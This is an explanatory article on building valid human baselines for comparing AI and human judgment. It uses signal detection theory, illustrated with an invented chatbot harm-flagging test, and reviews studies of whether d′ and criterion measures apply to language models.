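# Designing valid human baselines for comparing AI and human judgment

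## What a human baseline is and four ways a comparison goes wrong

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task that researchers give to an AI model. Claims that a model "outperforms doctors" or "has reached expert level" rely on such a baseline. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human abilities. A large sample of people does the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Many comparisons don't meet this standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a common problem, in which people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model gets only the question. A gap in scores may then come from the testing conditions rather than a difference in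 ability.

The words "a stated group" matter because no task has a single human score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet-building tasks in finance, gives no human pass rate because the rate would depend on the modelers' experience, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading, and none of these has a standard setting. This is a fair objection to a single all-purpose number, but it is weaker once evaluators state what they want to find out, because that settles most of these choices.

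Safety decisions rely on human baselines partly because a raw score means little by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes question sets in biology and chemistry on which PhD-level experts scored 38% and 48% respectively. Without those baselines, a model's score of 45% in biology would look poor, even though it is higher than the experts' score. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, add that policy-makers and the public have intuitions about what people can do, so a human comparison conveys risk to them in a way that a benchmark score does not.

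Such comparisons also inform AI companies' safety policies, which rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, or tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for these evaluations, points out that companies' reports may describe a model as "above human average" without clearly defining the level of human expertise. A faulty baseline can lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards, or lead people to give a mediocre model work that humans were doing better.

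### An invented case

Suppose a chatbot company's safety team wants to know whether a model can flag harmful replies as well as the company's human reviewers. The team collects 200 replies. A panel of specialists has already determined that 50 are harmful and 150 are not. Twelve reviewers and the model then read every reply, one at a time, and answer "harmful" or "harmless".

Each reply is an item, meaning one thing to be judged. A trial is one judgment of one item by one person or one run of the model. The reviewers therefore produce 2,400 trials, and the model, run once, produces 200. The harmful replies are signal items, which have the property the team is looking for, and the harmless replies are noise items. The base rate is the share of items that are signal items, here 25%.

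Say the model's answers come out as follows.

| | Model answers "harmful" | Model answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful replies | 40 | 10 |
| 150 harmless replies | 30 | 120 |

The model's hit rate, the share of signal items that it calls signal, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Medical researchers call this sensitivity. The model's false-alarm rate, the share of noise items that it calls signal, is 30 out of 150, or 20%. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 160 out of 200, also 80%.

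Most headlines use accuracy, which can mislead without the other two figures. A reviewer who marked every reply in this set harmless would be right 75% of the time but would miss every harmful one.

Now suppose the average reviewer has exactly the same rates as the model. Neither side is better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, but any one of four small changes to the test is enough to make one side look better.

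### Four false headlines

**Confidence against accuracy.** A confidence score is a graded statement of certainty. It can be a person's rating, a percentage that the model states, or the probability that the model assigns to the word it outputs. The team averages the model's stated percentages over the 200 replies, gets 93%, and reports this beside the reviewers' accuracy as "Model 93%, reviewers 80%". But the 93% is the model's average stated confidence. Its accuracy is still 80%, so it is overconfident by 13 points.

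Good calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. It would remove the gap, but the team would also have no reason for the substitution, because they could have counted the right answers.

A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to which of its answers are right. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. On two-choice questions in French, they measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's ratings scored 0.71 and the models' stated confidence scored 0.57. In a task that called for a high or low wager on each answer, 37 of the 54 models made the same wager every time. The models' word probabilities did about as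 well as people's ratings, though, so the result depends on which confidence measure an evaluator picks.

**Pairs against single replies.** Suppose the reviewers still judge replies one by one (a single-item test), but the team gives the model pairs of replies, one harmful and one harmless, and it has to pick the harmful one (a forced choice). The model's underlying ability has not changed, but signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgments, predicts that it will now get about 88% right, so the headline becomes "Model 88%, reviewers 80%".

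Judging replies in pairs is easier than judging them one at a time, and human reviewers would gain as much from it as an AI would. A harmless reply with a nasty tone may look bad enough to flag on its own. In a pair, it causes an error only if the harmful reply looks milder, which happens less often. Judges comparing a pair also don't have to decide how bad a reply must be before they flag it.

Other differences in format may greatly affect the result of a comparison. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared eleven models with four human annotators on 20 scenarios. No model differed significantly from the annotators when answering on a rating scale, but nine did when writing open-ended answers.

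**A lower threshold for "harmful".** This time both the model and the reviewers judge single replies, but the model's instructions tell it to be cautious, so it labels replies harmful on weaker evidence. It now catches 45 of the 50 harmful replies, which raises its hit rate to 90%, and wrongly flags 52 of the 150 harmless ones, which raises its false-alarm rate to 35%. From the same 200 answers, someone who looks only at the hit rate will conclude that the model catches more harm than the reviewers, while someone who looks only at accuracy, which has dropped to 71.5%, will conclude that the model is less accurate than they are.

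Neither headline shows who is better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. The model misses fewer harmful replies but flags more harmless ones, and the reviewers could do nearly the same if the team gave them the same instructions. Signal detection theory calls this tendency response bias and measures it separately from discriminability, which is how well a judge tells signal from noise.

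The comparison also depends on the base rate. If four in five of the replies had been harmful, the same leaning towards flagging would have raised the model's accuracy to about 85%, above the reviewers' 80%. This leaning is worth knowing about because someone has to read the flagged replies, but it is not a difference in skill.

**Twenty replies.** Finally, suppose the team does everything else right but uses only 20 replies, five of them harmful. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will average 16 correct on such a test. By chance, it will get 18 or more on about one test in five, and 14 or fewer on about one in five. So even if the model and the reviewers are equally good, the test could easily show the model at 90% or 70% and the reviewers at 80%. The hit rate is even less reliable, because each harmful reply is worth 20 percentage points.

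Having twelve reviewers does not solve this problem. Averaging over their 240 trials smooths out personal slips, but they all judge the same 20 replies. If the draw included several odd ones, every reviewer saw them. A small test can also miss a real difference. The human rights comparison had 20 scenarios and four annotators, and the paper describes its human evaluation as limited. Its finding that no model differed significantly on the rating scale is therefore weak evidence that the models and the people agreed.

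Each of these faults can instead make the reviewers look better than they are. When faults occur together, the scores may show no difference even though a real one exists.

### Three questions a baseline may answer

A test that avoids all four faults can still use the wrong people. The right choice depends on what the evaluators want to know, and three different questions are often described as comparing a model with humans.

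The flagging team wants to know whether the model can replace the current reviewers, so the right baseline is those reviewers working with their usual time, guidelines and tools. Outside experts would set a standard that the current review process does not meet either. Because the team has an answer key, it can directly compare the model's hit and false-alarm rates with the reviewers'.

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers judge a model by its agreement with human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes each annotator in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. If it does so for at least half of the annotators, the test counts replacing the annotators with the model as justified. This procedure requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026)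 removes that requirement. It draws at least three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, the swap may raise disagreement by no more than a tenth. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

Scoring a model by its agreement with human reviewers can penalize it for correct answers. If all twelve reviewers overlook the same sort of veiled threat, a model that catches it will disagree with them and score lower. Omar and colleagues intend their test for tasks where human judgment defines the correct label, and in such tasks this problem does not arise in the same form. It does arise when the correct label depends on whether harm later occurs.

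A second question is whether a model has reached a danger threshold that evaluators have set by expert performance. This calls for a baseline of relevant experts rather than the company's reviewers or the public. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits their aim of placing AI systems on the range of general human ability. That sample would be useless for judging whether a model knows as much as a virologist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a threshold of 31% for one of its virology tests, roughly the 80th-percentile score among 36 expert virologists, whose mean score was 22.1%.

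For this purpose, it matters only whether the model's best performance passes the threshold, not whether the model makes the same mistakes as the experts or could do their jobs. Poor test conditions can badly distort the comparison. Experts tested in a hurry or without their normal tools will score too low, which lowers the threshold. A model tested with poor prompts will seem safer than it is.

Researchers may also ask whether a model judges the way people do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which means matching or beating people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which means reproducing their errors, uncertainty and spread of opinion. A calculator, for example, beats people's accuracy at arithmetic without reproducing their errors. Researchers studying human-like performance may get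 little help from an answer key. They need enough people from the population they want to describe to answer each item so that they can see how answers vary.

Ying and colleagues showed this with 117 participants and samples from nine published benchmarks of social, moral and commonsense judgment. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on that task would disagree with these participants more than half the time. Participants also rated their judgment and their confidence in it on separate scales, so that "fairly supportive" could not be mistaken for "probably supportive".

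*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 50 models with people's answers, using 258 experiments from cognitive science. It measured how much of the variation in people's average answers each model's answers accounted for. On text experiments, the best model reached 0.59, while the agreement between two halves of the human sample was 0.93. Newer and larger models did better, but the gains were much slower than on mathematics and coding tests.

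Hou and colleagues found that models can also resemble people only superficially. In one of their tasks, a person or model reads a series of letters and says whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Decoy letters, designed to look like matches, fooled both people and models more often than ordinary non-matching letters did. But the models also wrongly reported a match on 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The models had at most 141 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the gap may be different for the strongest current systems.

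The table of hits and false alarms cannot show how likeness matters in practice to the flagging team. The model and a reviewer may each miss ten harmful replies out of 50. If they miss the same ten, adding the model as a second reader catches nothing new, but if none of their misses overlap, the two together catch all 50.

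## Theory: telling cases apart and leaning towards one answer

In the invented chatbot test, the model's scores rose and fell even though its ability to tell harmful replies from harmless ones stayed the same. Signal detection theory explains this by describing a judge with two numbers. Discriminability is how far apart signal and noise items lie for that judge, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge needs before answering "signal".

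Wixted's encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a noisy measurement. Someone holding 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other will sometimes judge the lighter weight to be heavier. Fechner realized that the frequency of such mistakes shows how far apart the two sensations are. In the 1950s researchers extended this reasoning to tests that present one item at a time. Most later work draws on Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), which set out the theory, and Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory: A User's Guide* (1991), the standard manual.

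In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America, L. H. Garland, pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recount that the disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers found that it was partly due to different response biases. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images flagging freely, and then to re-examine the flagged ones by a stricter standard.

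### Two bell curves and a criterion

Suppose two judges read chatbot replies one at a time and label each harmful or harmless. They are equally good at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, but one judge needs more evidence before calling a reply harmful.

The theory assumes that a single number can represent the overall evidence a judge gets from a reply. Here, that number is how harmful the reply seems to the judge. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a foggy night, when a faint sound of footsteps and a vague outline combine into a stronger or weaker impression that somebody is there.

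Replies of the same kind can produce different amounts of evidence of harm. Some harmless replies use violent words, and a person who reads the same reply twice may react differently each time. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from harmless replies follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the evidence from harmful replies follows another with the same spread but a higher average. The two curves overlap, so no rule based on this evidence can sort every reply correctly.

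Each judge therefore sets a criterion, a point on the evidence scale, and says "harmful" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A harmful reply above the criterion is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless reply above the criterion is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. The hit and miss rates sum to one, as do the false-alarm and correct-rejection rates, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to work out all four.

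In this example, the centres of the curves lie 1.5 standard deviations apart for both judges. The neutral judge puts the criterion halfway between them. With bell curves, 77.3% of harmful replies and 22.7% of harmless ones then fall above it. The cautious judge puts the criterion further right, at the centre of the harmful curve, so only 50% of harmful replies and 6.7% of harmless ones fall above it. Moving the criterion always trades one kind of error for the other. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, a judge has to reduce the overlap between the curves.

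### Calculating d′ and c

Evaluators cannot observe the curves directly, but they can infer them from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. To do this they use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value z(p) is the point that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(.50) = 0. Similarly, z(.773) = .75, z(.227) = −.75 and z(.067) = −1.5. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

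If a share F of the noise curve lies above the criterion, the criterion must be −z(F) standard deviations to the right of the noise curve's centre. If a share H of the signal curve lies above the criterion, the signal curve's centre must be z(H) to the right of the criterion. Adding the two distances gives the separation between the centres, which is the measure of discriminability, d′ ("d prime"):

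d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion measure, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the criterion:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For the neutral judge, d′ = .75 + .75 = 1.5 and c = 0. For the cautious judge, d′ = 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 and c = .75. A judge with a positive c is reluctant to say "signal", and one with a negative c says it readily. A model that flags more replies to be safe might ordinarily be called cautious, but its c is negative.

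These formulas also apply to the chatbot model that flagged more replies after the instructions changed. Its original rates of 80% and 20% give a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Its later rates of 90% and 35% give a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −0.45, so almost the entire change was in the criterion.

Published values need to be read with care. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the noise curve, which would give these two judges criteria of .75 and 1.5 instead of 0 and .75. Kornbrot (2005) warns in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* that psychologists often use "sensitivity" to mean discriminability, which is quite different from its medical meaning. And because z is infinite at 0 and 1, a judge with no false alarms has no finite d′ without a correction.

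Neither d′ nor c can be calculated from the hit rate alone. Wixted describes a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces, all of which they studied earlier, and says "yes" to every one. They may remember all the faces, or they may remember none and say "yes" to everything. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. A safety test containing only harmful requests has the same flaw if it is meant to measure how well a model recognizes harm.

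### How equal judges change places

Accuracy depends on the base rate, p, as well as on the judge:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

| | Neutral judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0 | .75 |
| Hit rate | 77.3% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy when half the items are signal | 77% | 72% |
| Accuracy when 10% of the items are signal | 77% | 89% |
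| Accuracy on pairs | 86% | 86% |

The neutral judge is right equally often on harmful and harmless replies, so the mix doesn't affect its overall accuracy. The cautious judge is right on about 93% of harmless replies but only 50% of harmful ones, so its overall accuracy rises as harmful replies become rarer. The two judges are equally accurate when about 37% of the replies are harmful. Someone comparing a cautious model with neutral human reviewers could therefore make either appear more accurate by choosing the mix of replies in the test set.

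The 89% is not much of an achievement either, since calling every reply harmless would score 90%.

### The ROC curve

The two judges' results are two points on the same receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from very strict to very lax. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the judge never says "harmful", and ends in the top right corner, where the judge always does. With a d′ of 1.5, it passes through the cautious judge's rates (F = .067, H = .50), the neutral judge's (.227, .773), and those of a judge who leans as far towards "harmful" as the cautious judge leans away from it (.50, .933). Discriminability determines which curve a judge is on, and the criterion determines the judge's position on that curve, called the operating point.

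The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve. It is .5 for a judge who cannot tell signal from noise, 1 for a perfect judge, and .86 for the two judges here.

A yes-or-no test gives one point. Evaluators can get more by asking the judge to be stricter or laxer in different rounds, or by changing the base rate or the rewards. Using confidence ratings is usually easier. With a five-point scale from "surely harmless" to "surely harmful", an evaluator first counts only the top rating as "harmful", then the top two, and so on, which gives four points. Evaluators can use a model's graded score in the same way, with a cut-off at each value.

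The estimated area depends on the number of points. Stanislaw and Todorov note that joining the points with straight lines generally underestimates the area. With one point, the straight-line area is (1 + H − F)/2, which is .77 for the neutral judge and .72 for the cautious one, although the area under their shared curve is .86. So a model that gives graded scores can have a larger estimated area than people who answer only yes or no, even if it is no better at telling cases apart.

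Averaging over people causes a similar problem. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) shows that when two people have the same curve but use the confidence scale differently, the average of their points falls below that curve. The same happens with yes-or-no answers. Averaging the rates of the neutral and cautious judges gives a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, which together give a d′ of 1.40. Averaging the cautious judge's rates with those of someone who leans equally far the other way would give a d′ of only 1.15. A model with a d′ of 1.5 would therefore appear to beat a panel of people who each have a d′ of 1.5 too. Calculating d′ for each person first avoids this, as long as each person's criterion doesn't change.

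### Why the area equals accuracy on pairs

A judge who must pick the harmful reply from a pair (a forced choice) needs no criterion, because they can choose the reply with stronger evidence of harm.

Suppose the harmful reply produces an amount of evidence x. The judge is right if the harmless reply produces less than x. The chance of that is the share of harmless replies below x, which is the correct-rejection rate, 1 − F, of a judge whose criterion is at x. Accuracy on pairs is therefore the average of 1 − F over the values of x that harmful replies produce.

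Now cut the area under the ROC curve into thin horizontal strips. Each strip corresponds to one position of the criterion. It runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, so its length is 1 − F, and its thickness is the small share of harmful replies whose evidence lies at that criterion. Adding up the strips gives the same average:

accuracy on pairs = ∫ (1 − F) dH = AUC

This argument holds only if the two replies in a pair produce evidence independently and the judge has no preference for either position. The evidence does not have to be normally distributed.

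With equal bell curves there is also a simple formula. The difference between the two amounts of evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the noise from both replies contributes. The judge is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 1.5 gives Φ(1.06), or 86%. Both judges get this score, whatever their criteria. The chatbot model's d′ of 1.68 gives the 88% in the earlier false headline.

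The factor of √2 can also cause an error if an evaluator scores the pairs as a yes-or-no test, treating "the second reply is the harmful one" as the signal. Landy shows that the resulting d′ is √2 times the single-item value, so these judges would score 2.12 instead of 1.5. A table comparing a model's 2.12 on pairs with a person's 1.5 on single replies would show a large gap even though the two are equally able to tell harmful replies from harmless ones.

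Independence can fail when the two replies share something, such as a prompt. If a difficult prompt raises or lowers the evidence from both replies, that shared effect cancels out when they are compared. If half of the variance were shared in this way, the two judges would get 93% of pairs right.

Wixted, like Brady and colleagues, recommends forced choice to researchers who only want to compare performance, because it involves no criterion and so percentage correct is a sound measure. People can still lean towards one side. Brady and colleagues cite work in which some participants judged the word on the left and ignored the other one, though several other studies found little such bias. They advise putting the signal on each side equally often and checking afterwards that the answers split about evenly between the two sides.

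### When the curves have different spreads

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot check either assumption with a yes-or-no test. According to Verde, Macmillan and Rotello, many studies support the bell shape but far fewer support equal widths. In tests of memory and visual detection, signal items usually vary more than noise items. Harmful replies might also vary more than harmless ones, since some are blatant and others are veiled.

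Suppose the harmful curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one, but the distance between their centres and the two judges' criteria are unchanged. The cautious judge's rates are still 50% and 6.7%, so the formula still gives a d′ of 1.5. The neutral judge's hit rate drops to 69%, which gives a d′ of 1.25. The cautious judge now appears to discriminate better, even though both judges have the same evidence and differ only in their criteria.

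The measure d_a allows for this. It divides the distance between the centres by a kind of average (the root mean square) of the two standard deviations. With the noise curve's standard deviation set to 1, a distance of μ and a signal standard deviation of σ, this is

d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

or, in terms of the two rates, with s = 1/σ,

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Both judges now have a d_a of 1.18. When the spreads are equal, d_a equals d′. Accuracy on pairs becomes Φ(d_a/√2), which is 80% here. Using the cautious judge's d′ of 1.5 instead would have predicted 86% and set the human standard too high for a model tested on pairs.

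To calculate d_a, evaluators must know s, which they can't work out from one pair of rates. They need several points on the ROC curve, usually from confidence ratings. If the evidence is normally distributed, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with slope s.

The error in d′ can be large. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reanalyzed 11 datasets with 1,152 people who said whether a faint pattern or letter was present. Average d′ was 1.85, while average d_a was 1.43 when estimated from confidence ratings and 1.36 when estimated from response times. The more cautious the person, the more d′ tended to exceed d_a. Unequal spread may not explain the whole gap, because ratings and response times often carry less information about accuracy than the standard theory assumes. In some datasets the difficulty also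 changed during the test, which can widen the signal curve. Spreads are closer to equal in tasks where people tell two patterns apart, so d′ from a detection task may not be comparable with d′ from a discrimination task.

Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, simulated experiments in which two conditions had identical discriminability but different criteria. A valid measure should find a significant difference about 5% of the time, by chance. When the evidence for the two kinds of case had unequal spreads, d′ found one far more often. This error became more frequent with more data, and occurred in nearly every run with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition. When the evidence followed bell curves, d_a stayed near 5%, partly because the simulations used the same curves that d_a assumes. d′ was also valid when the bell curves had equal spreads. Hit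 rate minus false-alarm rate, which is equivalent to accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each kind of case, failed with bell curves whether or not their spreads were equal.

Measuring only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per judge can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Brady and colleagues, Tim and John each try to recognize 1,000 objects they have seen among 1,000 they haven't. Tim has 900 hits and 500 false alarms, and John has 800 hits and 150 false alarms. John has the higher d′, 1.88 to Tim's 1.28, and the other common measures also rank him first. But if Tim adopts John's stricter standard, he gets 850 hits and only 100 false alarms, which is better than John on both rates. Tim had the better memory, but d′ ranked him lower because his evidence did not follow the bell curves of equal width that d′ assumes. Experiments are needed to find out whether the evidence inside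 a language model follows them.

### What d′ leaves out

Even with a perfectly measured d′, a company needs to know how bad each kind of error is to choose between judges. Suppose each judge screens 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The neutral judge misses about 23 harmful replies and wrongly flags 204 harmless ones. The cautious judge misses 50 and wrongly flags 60. If the two errors are equally bad, the cautious judge is better, with 110 errors against 227. If a miss does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, the neutral judge is better, because its errors do as much damage as about 430 false alarms, against 560 for the cautious judge. The two judges do equal damage when a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm.

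The general formula for the expected cost of judging one item is

p × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm

Accuracy treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, which they seldom are in safety work. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where a false alarm leads to a second search and a miss may let a bomb onto a plane.

The case for reporting expected cost instead of d′ is that it describes the work a judge will do. Suppose a third judge is neutral but has a d′ of only 1.2. At a 10% base rate, with misses weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms, this judge's total is 521, compared with 560 for the cautious judge. Anyone choosing between them by d′ would pick the cautious judge, despite the higher total.

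Defenders of d′ can answer that the cautious judge's problem is easy to fix. Landy derives the criterion that minimizes expected cost. Measured from the midpoint, it is

best c = (1/d′) × [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Rare signals raise the best criterion, and costly misses lower it. In this example the two effects nearly cancel, so the best c is close to zero. Moving there would reduce the cautious judge's cost from 560 to about 431. The third judge is already almost at the best criterion and has very little to gain. The higher d′ thus shows which judge can improve more without getting any better at recognizing harm.

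The formula also shows that accuracy can be a poor goal. If both errors are equally bad and 10% of replies are harmful, the best c for our original judges is about 1.46. They would then be right 91% of the time but miss three quarters of the harmful replies.

Separating the two numbers also helps in choosing a remedy. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually due to a change in response bias, and that remedies for response bias would fail if the inspectors were instead becoming less able to tell faulty items from good ones.

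Wixted argues that "every measure of accuracy implies a theory", in reply to researchers who prefer accuracy because it seems to need none. If equal accuracy on a half-and-half test means equal ability, then hit rate minus false-alarm rate must stay constant as a judge becomes stricter. The neutral judge should then still catch 61% of harmful replies after cutting false alarms to 6.7%. Under equal bell curves, the same judge would catch 50%. Accuracy therefore implies a straight ROC line, which would fit evidence that is either present or absent with nothing in between.

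Wixted's point is convincing when evaluators use accuracy to measure ability, but less so when they only want to count the errors a judge made on a representative set of items, because the count needs no assumption about hidden evidence. Hit and false-alarm rates are the most useful results to publish, since readers can use them to calculate expected cost for their own base rate and costs, and also d′ if they accept its assumptions.

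The defence of d′ also assumes that the judge can move to a better criterion. This is simple for software with a graded score and an adjustable cut-off, but harder for people. Kornbrot and Landy both report that when base rates or rewards change, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Landy adds that a person's criterion can drift during a single round of testing. A human panel may therefore not reach the performance that its d′ would allow with a better criterion.

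A single figure for discriminability can also mislead when two ROC curves cross. Suppose one judge's harmful curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one, with the centres 1.5 apart, and a second judge has equal spreads and a d′ of 1.3. The second judge has the larger area under the ROC curve, .82 to .80. But if the company can tolerate false alarms on only 2.3% of harmless replies, the first judge catches 37% of the harmful ones and the second catches 24%. Brady and colleagues suggest measuring only the relevant part of the area in such cases. Their example is eyewitness identification, where nobody would use a procedure with a high false-alarm rate.

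Expected cost can also be misleading when the judges are people, because the calculation assumes that their hit and false-alarm rates will be the same at work as in the test. People who learn that harmful replies are rare tend to become more reluctant to flag them. The neutral judge's 77% hit rate on a test where half the replies are harmful may well be lower at work, where one in ten is. To estimate the expected cost of human reviewers' errors, evaluators need to test them at close to the base rate they will see at work.

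## Laboratory tests of whether the theory fits language models

Researchers can calculate d′ and c for a language model from its hits and false alarms, but the two numbers may not mean what they mean for a person. Researchers can test whether the theory fits by changing only the judge's reasons for saying "signal", for instance by paying more for hits or announcing that signals are common. This should change c but not d′. If d′ also changes, a gap in d′ between a model and a person may come from the instructions.

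### Telling a model how common AI text is

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this test on six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model came in two versions: a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a post-trained one, which developers have turned into an assistant. The models read German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries and answered whether a human or an AI had written each text, with AI text as the signal. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%, while the texts stayed the same.

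There were 72 comparisons, one for each combination of six models, two versions, three sets of texts and two orders of the answer options. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c towards "AI" in 48 of them. In the other 24, c did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares.

The result for d′ is less clear. It changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four. In the 14 comparisons free of near-constant answering, c moved in all 14 and d′ moved in three. This is close to what the theory predicts, but 14 comparisons is a small sample.

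Laubrock calculated d′ from the area under the ROC curve of a graded preference, the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". If the base-rate sentence had added the same amount to this preference for every text, the texts would have kept their order and d′ would not have changed. Unequal spreads, which can make d′ drift when only the criterion has moved, therefore do not explain the change here. In the base models the shift in preference was nearly uniform. In most post-trained models it differed considerably from text to text, so the sentence did more than move a criterion.

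The shifts were also mostly the wrong size. Raising the share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds that a text is AI-written from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models moved by only 6% to 51% of that amount. People also usually adjust too little. Five of the six post-trained models moved 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, partly because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds to everything. The shift also depended on wording, and for one model, Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61.

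So if a team tells both its reviewers and a model that a quarter of the replies are harmful, the instructions are not equivalent. The reviewers will probably underreact and the model may overreact, which would show up as a difference in c.

### When the answer never changes

With the plain prompt, models in this experiment gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

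If a model gives the same answer every time, d′ cannot be measured from its yes-or-no answers. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0 or both 1, and z is infinite at those values. The same record could come from a judge that cannot tell the texts apart or from an excellent judge with an extreme criterion.

Evaluators often avoid the infinities by adding half a case to each count of hits and false alarms and one to each total. This keeps the software running but can produce a spurious result. In the chatbot example, with 50 harmful and 150 harmless replies, a model that never flags anything has a corrected hit rate of 0.5/51 and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/151, which gives a d′ of 0.38. A model that flags everything gets −0.38. Both figures come entirely from the unequal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

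Laubrock could still calculate d′, a measure of discriminability, in these conditions because a model's graded preference varies even when its answer doesn't. A model may call every text human but have a slightly weaker preference for that answer when the text is AI-written. However, d′ then describes a ranking that doesn't appear in the model's answers, and a person who said "human" 300 times would leave no comparable record.

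Several of the graded results were below zero. Post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that its preference for the answer "AI" was stronger on human texts than on AI texts. No criterion can cause that, because the same criterion applies to every text. The models' internal activity did contain information that distinguished the two kinds of text. Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read this activity, and they separated human from AI chat messages with a median d′ of 1.35. The d′ of a model's answers therefore measures how well it answers the question as asked, and can be far lower than the d′ someone could get from the same model by other means.

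### Temperature changes the answers being judged

A language model chooses each word at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likelier words. If one candidate word scores 2 points above another, the model is e^(2/T) times as likely to choose it, where T is the temperature. That is about 7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 2.7 times at a temperature of 2. At 0.1, the lower-scoring word has practically no chance.

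Temperature doesn't change a model's underlying scores, so it seems to act only on the criterion, as changing the payoffs does for a person. Cacioli (2026) preregistered and tested this prediction in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials.

This study unusually treats the model's own right answers as signal and its own wrong answers as noise. The evidence is the average log-probability of the words in an answer, so the AUC is the chance that a right answer has a higher average log-probability than a wrong one.

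The prediction failed. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from about −2.88 to −1.40, as expected, but it also raised the AUC by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and question set. The higher temperature also lowered accuracy. On trivia questions, the Llama 3 base model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

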